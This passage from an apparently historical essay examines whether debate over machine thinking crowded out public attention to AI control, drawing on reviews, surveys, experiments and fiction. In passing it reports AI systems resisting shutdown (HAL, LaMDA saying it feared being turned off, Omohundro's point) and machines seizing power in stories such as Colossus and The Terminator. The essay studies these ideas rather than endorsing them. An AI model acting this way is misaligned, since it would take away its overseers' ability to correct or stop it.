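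The entry for McCarthy relies on Weizenbaum's summary of McCarthy's main points, which may be unfair because Weizenbaum was angry. The label "partly" also covers reviews that differ widely. Jahoda reported arguments about what machines can do because Taube had made them, while Gordon raised the nature of intelligence himself to discuss control.

Book reviews are useful evidence about framing because readers can check them against the books, which they can't do with a newspaper story about computers in general. Comparing Searle's review with what Bostrom wrote about consciousness in *Superintelligence* shows that Searle treated real motivation as essential to Bostrom's argument, which did not use it. The reviews also count against a broad version of the claim that the "can machines think" debate displaced attention to AI goals and control. Four of the seven reviewers discussed control at some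 length, and of the three who reviewed *Superintelligence*, only Searle dismissed the danger because machines have no minds.

Four out of seven is too small a sample to show how reviewers in general behaved. A few more reviews could easily change the result, particularly reviews from the missing decades. The seven reviews also had unequal audiences. Searle wrote for a well-known literary magazine, while Goertzel's article ran to more than thirty pages in an online journal about future technology. If reviews that discuss control tend to appear in specialist publications, general readers would see them less often than the table suggests, but seven cases are too few to establish that.

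Readers' reactions to the reviews are even harder to establish, and the few people who recorded their reactions to Searle disagreed. Levine was apparently persuaded, judging by the word "explains" in his title. Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the *Hedgehog Review* essay, accepted that computers have no psychology, but he thought the greater danger was already present in people's habit of behaving as though computers believe and desire things. In 2022, eight years after the review came out, a member of an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, asked whether Searle's argument meant that many of them were wasting their time on AI. The member saw an argument about minds as a possible reason to stop working on control. The first person to reply said that Searle's arguments were "just not that relevant".

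All of these readers cared enough about the subject to write about it, unlike most of the public. Whatever effect Searle had on his readers, he did not keep the subject out of the news. MIRI found most coverage of Bostrom's concerns surprisingly thoughtful, despite its clichés. Goertzel found that by late 2015, people who heard he was building intelligent machines were fairly likely to ask whether Stephen Hawking wasn't worried that such a machine would kill everybody.

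## Opinion surveys and experiments

In 1963 a sociologist working for IBM found that Americans who felt uneasy about computers were troubled mainly by the idea of a thinking machine, and less by the threat to jobs. Later pollsters asked about dehumanization, employment and, by the 2010s, threats to humanity. Experimenters have since tested whether hearing about one danger from AI makes people less concerned about another, and have found that it mostly does not.

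### Lee's survey of 1963

In May 1963, Robert Lee's staff interviewed 3,000 people, a cross-section of the American public. Lee presented his figures at two academic conferences in 1964, described the findings in words in the computer-industry magazine Datamation in December 1966, and published a paper on them in 1970.

Few of the people he surveyed had ever seen a computer. They knew about computers from newspapers and television, especially election broadcasts, but were fascinated by them and often called them "amazing" or "astounding". They also understood fairly well what computers were for, and mentioned payrolls, scientific research, space guidance and military defence.

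Lee found two attitudes toward computers. The dominant one was that the computer is a beneficial tool. The other was an "undercurrent of uneasiness" about the computer as an autonomous thinking machine. He described the two as completely independent, so how strongly someone held one would not help predict how strongly they held the other. Someone could be delighted that computers guided spacecraft and still be disturbed that they might be cleverer than people.

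Lee attributed the unease mainly to hurt pride, not to the threat that automation posed to jobs. People felt that a thinking machine would make humans less special, a shock he compared to those delivered by Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Turing had described much the same feeling on the radio in 1951. Lee's result is better evidence than any headline that ordinary people cared whether machines could think. It also weakens the suggestion that worry about jobs kept people from worrying about anything else, although the industry's own publicity campaign had been about jobs.

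Lee listed several popular misconceptions about the thinking machine: that a computer can solve any problem, that it is always right, and that it is "some sort of autonomous entity". He thought they led people to see the machine as "independent of man's will". These people apparently associated the idea of a thinking machine with a vague idea of a machine that nobody controls, which is the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts.

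Lee wanted to correct the misconceptions, and complained that the public did not understand how much programmers contribute or the saying "garbage in, garbage out". He used the saying to explain that people do the real work of solving problems. It can support Wiener's warning equally well, because a machine that follows bad instructions will produce bad results. Someone who accepted Lee's explanation could have stopped fearing an autonomous machine without ever considering a machine that follows its instructions but has the wrong objective, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory.

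Unease was greatest among people who had the least to do with computers. Lee found that among college-educated people without technical training, those who had indirect contact with computers through their work or acquaintances were less uneasy than the rest. He found almost no unease among people who used computers directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found much the same among about 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and thought the public's unease was a passing phase.

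Lee was less sure. He expected secretaries, salespeople and students to start using computers, and he wondered how they would react to programs that adapt and hold a conversation. His comparison also cannot show that familiarity calms people, since people who dislike computers may avoid jobs that involve them.

### The wording of the statements

Martin gives five examples of the statements with which people agreed:

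| Statement | Subject |
|---|---|
| "they can think like a human being thinks" | Thinking |
| "they sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people" | Intelligence, and how it makes people feel |
| "there is no limit to what these machines can do" | Ability |
| "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening" | Fear, with no cause given |
| "they are so amazing that they stagger your imagination" | Wonder |

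None of the five statements is about what goals a machine would pursue or whether people could stop it. A reader of Wiener who feared a war-game machine with a bad definition of victory could have agreed that computers were frightening, but so could someone who found the blinking lights eerie, and Lee could not have told their answers apart. The statement that computers are frightening also calls them "electronic brain machines", so the interviewers were using the comparison with brains that Hartree had objected to in 1946.

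The wording of these statements affects which attitudes a researcher can find. Lee looked for answers that went together, and people cannot reveal a worry about badly chosen objectives by agreeing with statements about cleverness and wonder. Some of the emphasis on thinking in his results may therefore come from the questionnaire. Martin's five statements are only examples, though, and Lee may have used others that came closer to control. He had also done a good deal of exploratory work to find out what people thought before he wrote the questionnaire, and he would probably have noticed if many of them had brought up machines with the wrong aims.

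### From 1971 to 1991

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an association of computing societies, and *Time* magazine surveyed the American public. A short 1972 report in the journal *Computer*, probably about this survey, gives the general result in its title: *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*.

Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, compared two of the 1971 results with its own in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). In the magazine's survey, 37 per cent of adults agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, compared with 54 per cent of the AFIPS and *Time* sample in 1971. The magazine called this "a rather positive shift in attitude", but the two samples may have been very different. Creative Computing printed its questionnaire in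 the magazine, and people who answer a computer magazine's questions are likely to think better of computers than the public does.

In the magazine's survey, 92 per cent of adults agreed with the other statement, that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in 1971. Only 67 per cent of young people agreed. Someone could agree because a computer printed their gas bill and bank statement, even if that computer had a sensible objective and an operator who could switch it off, so agreement need not reflect concern about control.

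The magazine's mid-1970s questionnaire on computers and society had 17 statements, and at least 16 of them were about neither machine thinking nor people's ability to correct or stop a machine. They covered topics such as employment, elections and whether computers are "a tool just like a hammer or lathe". Because the questionnaire had little or nothing on machine thinking, that topic cannot have taken the place of questions about control.

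A Canadian survey suggests that belief in intelligent computers was not very common either (Government of Canada, 1972). Sixty per cent of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine, and about a fifth saw it as "another appliance". Only 16 per cent saw it as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those (less than 8 per cent of the whole sample) thought it more intelligent than the average person. These figures do not show how much Canadians had thought about machine minds, because people can be interested in the question without believing that the answer is yes. But they are a reason to be careful with Martin's statement that "a significant number" of people regarded computers as awesome thinking machines, since she gave no percentages.

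Martin traced that attitude from Lee's survey through the AFIPS and *Time* survey to one by Morrison in 1981 and another by Turnipseed and Burns in 1991. She thought headlines had helped create it, and that it may have slowed people's acceptance of computers at work. In *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (Morrison, 1983), Australians also worried that computers would take jobs and dehumanize people, and expressed "disquiet over the control computers could exercise over their lives".

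Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, starting from a North American study of 1970. The description of that study, with its "beneficial tools" and "awesome thinking machines", matches Lee's. If so, the interviews took place in 1963, eighteen years before the Australian survey and in another country. Martin and Morrison may both be right, because many people could still have found computers awesome in 1981 while worrying more about work and privacy. What the Australians meant by control is also uncertain. A computer can control someone's life by working exactly as a government department or an employer intends. That problem concerns who owns the machine, not whether its owner can correct it.

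### Asking directly about danger

By the mid-2010s pollsters were asking people whether AI might endanger humanity, but some questions still combined machine minds with their effects. Monmouth University asked Americans about machines "with the ability to think for themselves", and 72 per cent said that having them would hurt jobs and the economy. Respondents might have given the same answer about machines that could do the work without thinking. Because the question included the description, nobody can tell how much it affected their answers.

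Monmouth also asked about the risks of AI to humanity. Among people who relied on technology a great deal in everyday life, 36 per cent were concerned, compared with 56 per cent of those who did not rely on it at all. Lee similarly found that people who were remote from computers were the most uneasy. In the Monmouth survey, concern did not differ substantially with how much people had heard about recent developments in AI. This does not fit well with the simple view that news coverage determines concern, though people who hear a lot about AI hear reassuring stories as well as alarming ones.

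In a British Science Association survey, 36 per cent of people in Britain said the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Sixty per cent expected robots and AI programs to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, and 46 per cent opposed giving a robot or an AI program a personality.

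GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report by AI governance researchers, came closer to asking what people wanted done. This American survey repeated a question from a 2017 European Union survey, and a large majority agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. That statement is hard to disagree with, and respondents might have been thinking of a robot arm with a guard rail, a law on personal data or a machine that resists being switched off.

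*Scary Robots* (2019) reports the most useful of these surveys for the history of AI control. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK through an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. About 85 per cent said they had heard of AI. When asked to describe it to a friend, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, and 42 per cent mentioned computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions.

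Everyone who had heard of AI then considered four hopes and four fears about it. The fear that Cave and colleagues called "Uprising" was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". The answers varied a great deal with what they asked about it:

| Question about computers becoming more powerful than people | Share |
|---|---|
| Have you heard this in the media or in conversation? | 44% had |
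| Are you concerned or excited? | 45% concerned, 7% excited |
| Is it likely to come true? | 30% likely, 16% unlikely |
| Will it affect you personally in your lifetime? | 20–23% yes, depending on age |

A newspaper could truthfully have reported that nearly half of British people were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than humans, or that only about a fifth expected this to affect them. The results also depend on the thresholds used. People rated likelihood from 1 to 10, and Cave and colleagues counted 8 or more as "likely" and 3 or less as "unlikely", so more than half of the sample fell into neither group.

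If the answers to a single survey can differ this much, it would be a mistake to read surveys from different decades as a trend. In 1972, 16 per cent of Canadians thought the computer was intelligent, and in 2016, 36 per cent of Britons thought AI was a threat to survival. These surveys measured different beliefs in different countries, so they do not show that fear of AI more than doubled. Nor does the next figure, 30 per cent in 2019, show that fear fell after 2016. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question more than once, and it is too late to ask the public of 1963 whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal.

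Cave and colleagues' wording still leaves out much of the control question, since a computer could become more powerful than people and remain easy to correct, and a weak one could do harm because nobody checks it. A large share of respondents, 44 per cent, had heard of machines becoming more powerful than people. More had heard the fear that AI would replace humans in jobs and relationships (55 per cent), and more were concerned about it. Fast and Horvitz had found only a few paragraphs a year about loss of control in the *New York Times*, so people were presumably hearing the idea elsewhere. A few respondents mentioned films and television programmes, including *The Terminator*.

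About 62 per cent of respondents also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or governments, some thought that technology advances whatever anyone does, and an older respondent asked who was going to listen to an 80-year-old. This is a loss of public control over the people who build the machines, which is different from losing control of the machines themselves. It could discourage someone from paying attention to machine objectives even if they fully understood the danger, whatever they thought about machine consciousness.

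### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Surveys can show what people believe at one time, but not whether thinking about one subject makes them think less about another. Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often argue that such warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, like biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, called it the distraction hypothesis.

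This claim has the same form as the displacement claim, except that stories about AI escaping human control are the distraction, rather than control being the issue people neglect. If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among issues, both effects would be likely.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the last. All were Americans except for 1,500 people in Britain who took part in the May experiment. The researchers assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

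In February, the researchers asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realized that participants might be confusing how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and in June they asked all three questions.

The headlines about existential threats worked, in that people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same people would also rate the immediate harms lower than the control group did. These were the differences:

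| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts, but most are small enough to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, about three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After adjustment for the number of tests, only the February increase in capability was clearly significant.

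Only one result supports the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who had read about existential threats thought the immediate harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. This result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and disappeared in June, when the sample was larger. The experiments do not rule out a small effect on how serious the immediate harms seem, but they give no consistent sign of one. Immediate harms remained the greater concern in every group when people rated what AI was capable of and likely to do.

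*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes that worries about AI generally add to one another and that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The general point may well be right, and Lee's two independent attitudes at least fit the idea that people don't have a fixed amount of feeling about computers to divide up. However, the post's argument is about worries, and much of the debate about whether machines can think was not about danger. Reading a philosopher's argument about the Chinese Room might affect people quite differently from reading about extinction.

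In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to engage the public in governing AI. They argued that people become more concerned when they hear about harms close to their own lives, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained action. The obstacles they named included that people avoid thinking about death and have difficulty imagining exponential growth. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since headlines can raise people's ratings of catastrophic risk without leading them to act.

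### Machines with and without minds

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger that people read about, but left out machine consciousness. Testing the no-will argument requires varying whether people are told that the machine is conscious. For example, everyone could read about Wiener's bottle factory, with half told that the machine is conscious and half told that it has no mind. The machine would do the same things in both versions. If people accept Samuel's reasoning, those told it has no mind should think the factory is safer and needs fewer precautions.

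The text would have to state the machine's abilities clearly, because readers may assume that a conscious machine is also more intelligent. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only mean that people fear capable machines, which is reasonable. Researchers would also need to ask about specific dangers, because someone told that the machine is conscious might worry about rebellion and overlook the bottles. A single "threat" rating could then rise even though people were paying less attention to the machine's objective.

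Surveys are less suited to showing cause and effect, even when they are about machine minds. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023 about AI systems that might have feelings. Such surveys can show whether people who see more of a mind in AI also feel more threatened by it. But some people may see a mind in AI because they feel threatened, and others may have picked up both ideas from the same film.

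The displacement claim is also about attention, which is harder to measure than concern. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about immediate harms, and the question would have reminded anyone who had forgotten about biased algorithms while reading about extinction. An open question asked first, about what comes to mind when people think of AI, would detect such forgetting better. Researchers could use it to test whether an article on machine consciousness makes people less likely to mention control.

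Even a clear result would transfer poorly to the 1950s or the 1980s. The 2024 participants answered immediately after reading five headlines, whereas the public of Lee's time had seen "electronic brain" in print for seventeen years. An effect too small to detect in one sitting might build up with repetition or wear off within a day. The participants had also seen ChatGPT arrive and had probably encountered both kinds of warning already. Most people in 1963 had never used a computer, so an article could do more to form their opinions.

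Another limitation of these experiments is that they test readers, not the editors who decide what readers see. People may well be able to worry about two things at once, but a front page has room for a limited number of stories. When the *New York Times* lost Wiener's article in 1949, its readers had no chance to consider his warning. To find out whether stories about thinking machines kept such articles out of print, a researcher would have to offer editors both kinds and see which they chose.

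## Other explanations for the neglect

Several things besides the debate about machine minds could have limited public attention to AI control. Computers may have been too weak to worry about, or failed forecasts may have discredited talk of advanced AI. People may have had more urgent fears, or work on control may have lacked institutional funding. These explanations lead to different predictions about when attention to control should have grown.

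| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Machines were too weak | Attention to control grows as machines become more capable, whatever people think about their minds |
| Forecasts failed and funders withdrew | Attention falls after the slumps of the early 1970s and late 1980s |
| Jobs, privacy and nuclear war came first | Attention grows when those fears fade |
| No institution stood behind the question | Attention grows after somebody sets one up |
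| The thinking question displaced it | Attention grows when debate about machine minds dies down |

### Weak machines

In 1972 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill spent two months surveying AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The council published his survey the next year, with replies by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Most of the robots he described played games or moved coloured blocks on a table. They needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, and their builders were struggling to give them the sort of coordination an octopus can learn. Programs that learned to recognize words from many speakers seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

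People could feel safe from crude machines without any theory of consciousness. In the 1950s Wiener himself reassured readers that a governing machine was too crude to take over on its own, and slow progress was one reason for the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009. Attention has grown since then as machines have become much more capable, which also fits this explanation.

Early computers were too weak to escape their operators, but this doesn't fully explain why control was neglected, because they were also too weak to think and people still argued for decades about whether they could. Perhaps the question of thinking drew more interest because it is about whether humans are special, while control sounds like a practical problem for whoever eventually owns a thinking machine.

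Some of the dangers Wiener described did not require a powerful machine. In his war-game example, the damage comes from missiles, which already existed, and a fairly simple program with a bad definition of victory could launch them. If people had judged the danger by what existing machines could do, this example should have worried them in the 1960s.

### Failed forecasts and lost funding

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) describes how the US defence research agency ARPA funded Simon, Newell and their colleagues generously for a decade, then began to cut its spending when the promised machines did not appear. Hans Moravec recalled researchers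 who felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more". Some lost almost all the money from contracts worth two million dollars a year.

Lighthill was just as disappointed with AI in Britain. He put much of the blame on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program considers more items. Ten objects can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion, so a faster computer helps little. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

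Failed forecasts could easily discredit warnings about control too. Scientists whom Lighthill respected had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he advised comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. I. J. Good was among the people he consulted. A reader who had just finished Lighthill's list of disappointments would have seen Good's warning about an ultraintelligent machine as another such prediction.

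The slump in AI explains the neglect much better after 1973 than before. Wiener published his article in *Science* in 1960 and *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964, when confidence in AI was high and funding was plentiful. If the later slump explains the neglect, the control question should have received more attention in those years. Instead, Samuel answered Wiener by denying that machines have a will.

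People also kept discussing machine minds through both slumps. Searle introduced the Chinese Room in 1980, and TIME put "Can Machines Think?" on its cover in 1996, a year after *New York Times* coverage of AI had reached its lowest point. A philosopher can discuss whether a machine could understand Chinese without expecting anyone to build one soon, but someone who warns about losing control of a machine needs readers to believe that it might exist.

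Alarm about Japan helped bring AI funding back in the early 1980s. According to Garvey, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of a Japanese government project with a budget of $500 million. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The US government responded with a billion-dollar programme of its own. Feigenbaum warned his audience about another country having better AI, which gave them a reason to build more of it but not to ask what goals it would have.

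By the late 1980s the new systems were disappointing their buyers too. Fast and Horvitz found that worry about AI's lack of progress in the *New York Times* peaked in 1988. Reporters who were writing about AI's failure to recognize objects had little reason to ask whether people could switch it off.

### Jobs, privacy and nuclear war

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation and similar technology between 1956 and 1963. President Kennedy said that unemployment caused by technology was the major domestic challenge of the 1960s, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Garvey argues that AI researchers' promises contributed directly to this alarm. Wiener's warnings about machines with the wrong purpose had far less support, and newspapers often portrayed him as a prophet of unemployment.

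Psychologists call the idea that one fear drives out another the *finite pool of worry*. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* by asking the same 1,858 people in the UK about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown. Their beliefs about its seriousness hardly changed. But among the UK tweets that the researchers collected, the share containing "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

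The displacement claim is about attention, so the fall in tweets suggests that one subject can crowd out another. The steady level of concern is less relevant to the 1960s. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, whereas few members of the public in 1964 had formed any view about badly chosen machine objectives. Discussion of jobs could have kept the subject out of conversation before people formed a view, but so could discussion of machine minds, and we cannot determine from a study of tweets about COVID-19 which mattered more.

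The history of the jobs alarm is evidence against a simple trade-off between fear of losing jobs and fear of losing control of machines. Fear of automation was fading by the late 1960s, partly because the promised machines had not arrived. Good's argument about the power switch and Darrach's article about Shaky both appeared in 1970, as a trade-off would predict, but no lasting public debate followed. People who stop expecting capable machines have less reason for either fear, so the two should tend to rise and fall together. Consistent with this, Fast and Horvitz found both growing in the *New York Times* in the last years of their study.

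Concern about privacy sometimes distracted people who might have pressed the question of control. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, recalls Weizenbaum warning a class of graduate students in 1976 not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. The fear of surveillance is a fear that the machine will do exactly what the government wants.

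Nuclear war also competed for public attention, but it gave writers their best examples. Wiener's most alarming example was a machine that launched missiles. In the late 1980s, "space weapons" was among the newspaper keywords most closely associated with AI, and one article suggested that AI might help run President Reagan's planned missile defences. Anyone worried about nuclear war had an obvious reason to ask what such a system would count as an attack and who could overrule it.

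### Institutions and money

ARPA was the main funder of American AI research through both booms, and it wanted more capable machines. In Britain, McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Science Research Council wanted Lighthill's survey to help it decide which funding requests to support. Lighthill sorted the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He had no category for research on whether a capable machine would do what people wanted.

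Lighthill came close to the subject once, when he discussed programs that might one day help to plan industry and the economy. He conceded that there would always be "serious difficulties" in establishing that a program's plans and decisions would be acceptable, then moved on to machine learning. The difficulty he described was a version of Wiener's problem, but he did not suggest funding research on it, even though his report was about how to spend research money.

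The thinking question needed much less support. Philosophers could work on it as part of their ordinary jobs, and Hugh Loebner could attract reporters with a small prize. Even after the Singularity Institute opened in 2000, newspaper coverage of AI control stayed low for most of a decade. The AAAI panel got more coverage in 2009, probably because its members were leading researchers reporters would take seriously.

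*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Distraction could still affect institutions because their resources are limited, and a grant committee that spends its budget on one project has to refuse another.

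Lack of money may have been part of the displacement rather than a separate explanation. If officials turned down work on control because they believed that a machine without a will could not be dangerous, the no-will argument would have reduced attention to control by influencing their funding decisions. Their letters and committee minutes could help show whether they reasoned this way. Lighthill's survey can't, because he neither recommended such work nor gave a reason for leaving it out.

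### Stories of machines taking over

Anyone who went to the cinema could have heard of machines escaping human control. The best-known stories differ in what goes wrong, so the no-will argument would work against some but not others.

| Story | What goes wrong | Does the danger come from a machine with a will? |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play (1920) | Artificial workers revolt after a scientist makes some of them more human | Yes |
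| *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story (1947) | Robots built to protect people forbid them to do almost anything | No |
| *Colossus*, D. F. Jones's novel (1966) and a 1970 film | A defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and uses nuclear weapons to rule | Partly, though people built it to keep the peace |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it | Partly |
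| *The Terminator* (1984) | A defence network decides to exterminate humanity | Yes |

Williamson explained Wiener's problem well three years before *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His robots, which are not hostile, carry out their instruction to guard people from harm so thoroughly that nobody is free. But *The Terminator* became far more famous, and Samuel or Searle could answer its version of the danger by saying that computers have no desires.

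These stories kept the idea of losing control in circulation when newspapers rarely mentioned it, and a few of Cave and colleagues' respondents still brought up *The Terminator* decades later. The stories may also have influenced the people who build AI. Axios' *AI+* (2026) describes the technology industry as "gripped" by a vision of AI from science fiction.

Fiction also made the subject easy to dismiss. Lighthill mentioned *Frankenstein* and modern science fiction to explain why scientists liked building robots, and asked how far they had a duty to satisfy the public's taste for them. The introduction to Pinker's essay lists HAL with other disaster scenarios: Pandora, suitcase nuclear bombs and the Y2K bug, the computer fault that people feared would cause chaos in 2000. Someone who groups a danger with these is unlikely to examine Good's reasoning about the power switch.

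*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts complained that popular stories distracted people from what AI could currently do. One pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk. The same is true of robot rebellions. A film about a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner would be hard to sell, so audiences mostly saw dangers that depend on a machine's character.

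Fiction probably kept the fear of AI takeover alive while making careful arguments about control look less serious. Nobody has shown how large either effect was. Fast and Horvitz found that AI's association with science fiction in the *New York Times* peaked in the early 1990s, when coverage of AI was falling. Fiction may have taken the place of research news, or editors may have come to regard AI as a subject for fiction.

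### Is "neglect" the right word?

Engineers worked on the control of ordinary machines throughout this period without asking whether the machines could think. For example, Smith's Aviation developed an automatic landing system for large aircraft. According to Lighthill, it performed better than human pilots, but Britain's Air Registration Board would not certify it without convincing evidence that it would fail less than one time in ten million. If this refers to landings, an airline with a thousand landings a day could expect a failure less than once in about 27 years.

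The board was asking whether the system would do what people wanted and how anyone could know that before trusting it with passengers. Both questions are part of the control question, and the board dealt with them more rigorously than most writers on intelligent machines did. Lighthill mentioned the system only to show how hard it was for AI to compete with conventional engineering.

But the board's problem was easier than the one posed by Wiener's war-game machine in two ways. Everyone agrees what a safe landing is, and engineers can test a landing system many times before it carries passengers.

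"Neglect" is a fair description of how people treated the question of what a capable machine might do with a badly chosen objective, which had few researchers and little serious coverage. It is too strong for control in general, which some people did study, or for the idea of machines taking over, which the public had heard of. The word also implies that people should have paid more attention. That criticism is debatable for 1950, when they could have done little, but fairer by 1970, when Good had suggested what to worry about and proposed an organisation to work on it.

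### The LaMDA episode and ChatGPT

Attention to control grew after the AAAI panel met in 2009, and again after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Fast and Horvitz checked their newspaper results against Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar trend in how often people who mentioned AI also mentioned losing control of it. If the simplest form of the displacement claim is right, interest in machine minds should have fallen over the same years.

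In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, was sentient. In Bloomberg's *Google Debate Over ‘Sentient’ Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022), researchers called the resulting argument a distraction. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, complained that everyone had "spent the whole weekend discussing sentience" instead of the harm that AI companies do. "Derailing mission accomplished," she wrote. The linguist Emily Bender explained that the derailing could work because, if people think of a program as a mind, a company can blame the software for a bad decision that the company is responsible for.

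This is contemporary testimony that talk of machine minds crowded out other subjects, but these were mainly prejudice in AI systems, the treatment of low-paid workers and the power of large companies, and only partly whether people can correct a machine. Like Wiener, Gebru and Bender also wanted more attention for their own subject.

*LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that in one transcript the chatbot called itself a person and said it feared being turned off. Lemoine treated these words as a reason to give LaMDA rights and hired a lawyer to defend it, whereas Omohundro had treated a machine's resistance to being turned off as a problem for its operators. LaMDA had learned from trillions of words of internet text, which presumably included many scenes like HAL's, so its words were poor evidence that it felt fear or would act to stop people from turning it off.

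OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT less than six months later, and governments soon took up the question of control. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and Downing Street discussed the question before the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The editors of *Nature* objected that talk of doomsday was hindering action on present risks. Within a year, critics had gone from calling talk of sentience a distraction to saying the same about talk of extinction.

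*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this kind of accusation. Critics had argued that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which made people more concerned about extinction. Similarly, ChatGPT may have increased interest in both machine minds and control. It gave millions of people a machine they could talk to, and conversation is the ability Turing's game was supposed to test.

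### Machine minds and control in 2025 and 2026

Machines then passed the game itself. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

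This did not settle whether machines think. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and they often judged by the style of the messages. Jones and Bergen were more interested in practical consequences. A program that people mistake for a person could replace workers, or trick people into giving away information. Good and Vinge had both imagined machines that got their way by talking to people, so the best-known test of machine thinking produced evidence relevant to control.

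The argument about consciousness also continued. On 16 September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, published *A warning about 'model welfare'*, which attacked the AI company Anthropic for telling its model Claude that Claude's moral status was uncertain. Suleyman (2026) wrote that AIs are not conscious and have no underlying motivations. Samuel had used similar premises in 1960 to conclude that machines were safe, but Suleyman concluded that controlling something more capable than all of humanity was already "an immense challenge". He thought training a machine to believe it might be conscious could make control impossible, because it might act as though it had rights.

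Suleyman argued that a false belief about consciousness could affect what a machine does, which would connect the two questions even if no machine is conscious. He offered little evidence that such a belief would have this effect. But his essay is a clear example of someone arguing at length about machine minds because he is worried about control.

By then, control had become a major concern within the industry. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI leaders feared losing control if they pressed ahead and falling behind if they slowed down. They wanted governments and other outsiders to impose limits on everyone.

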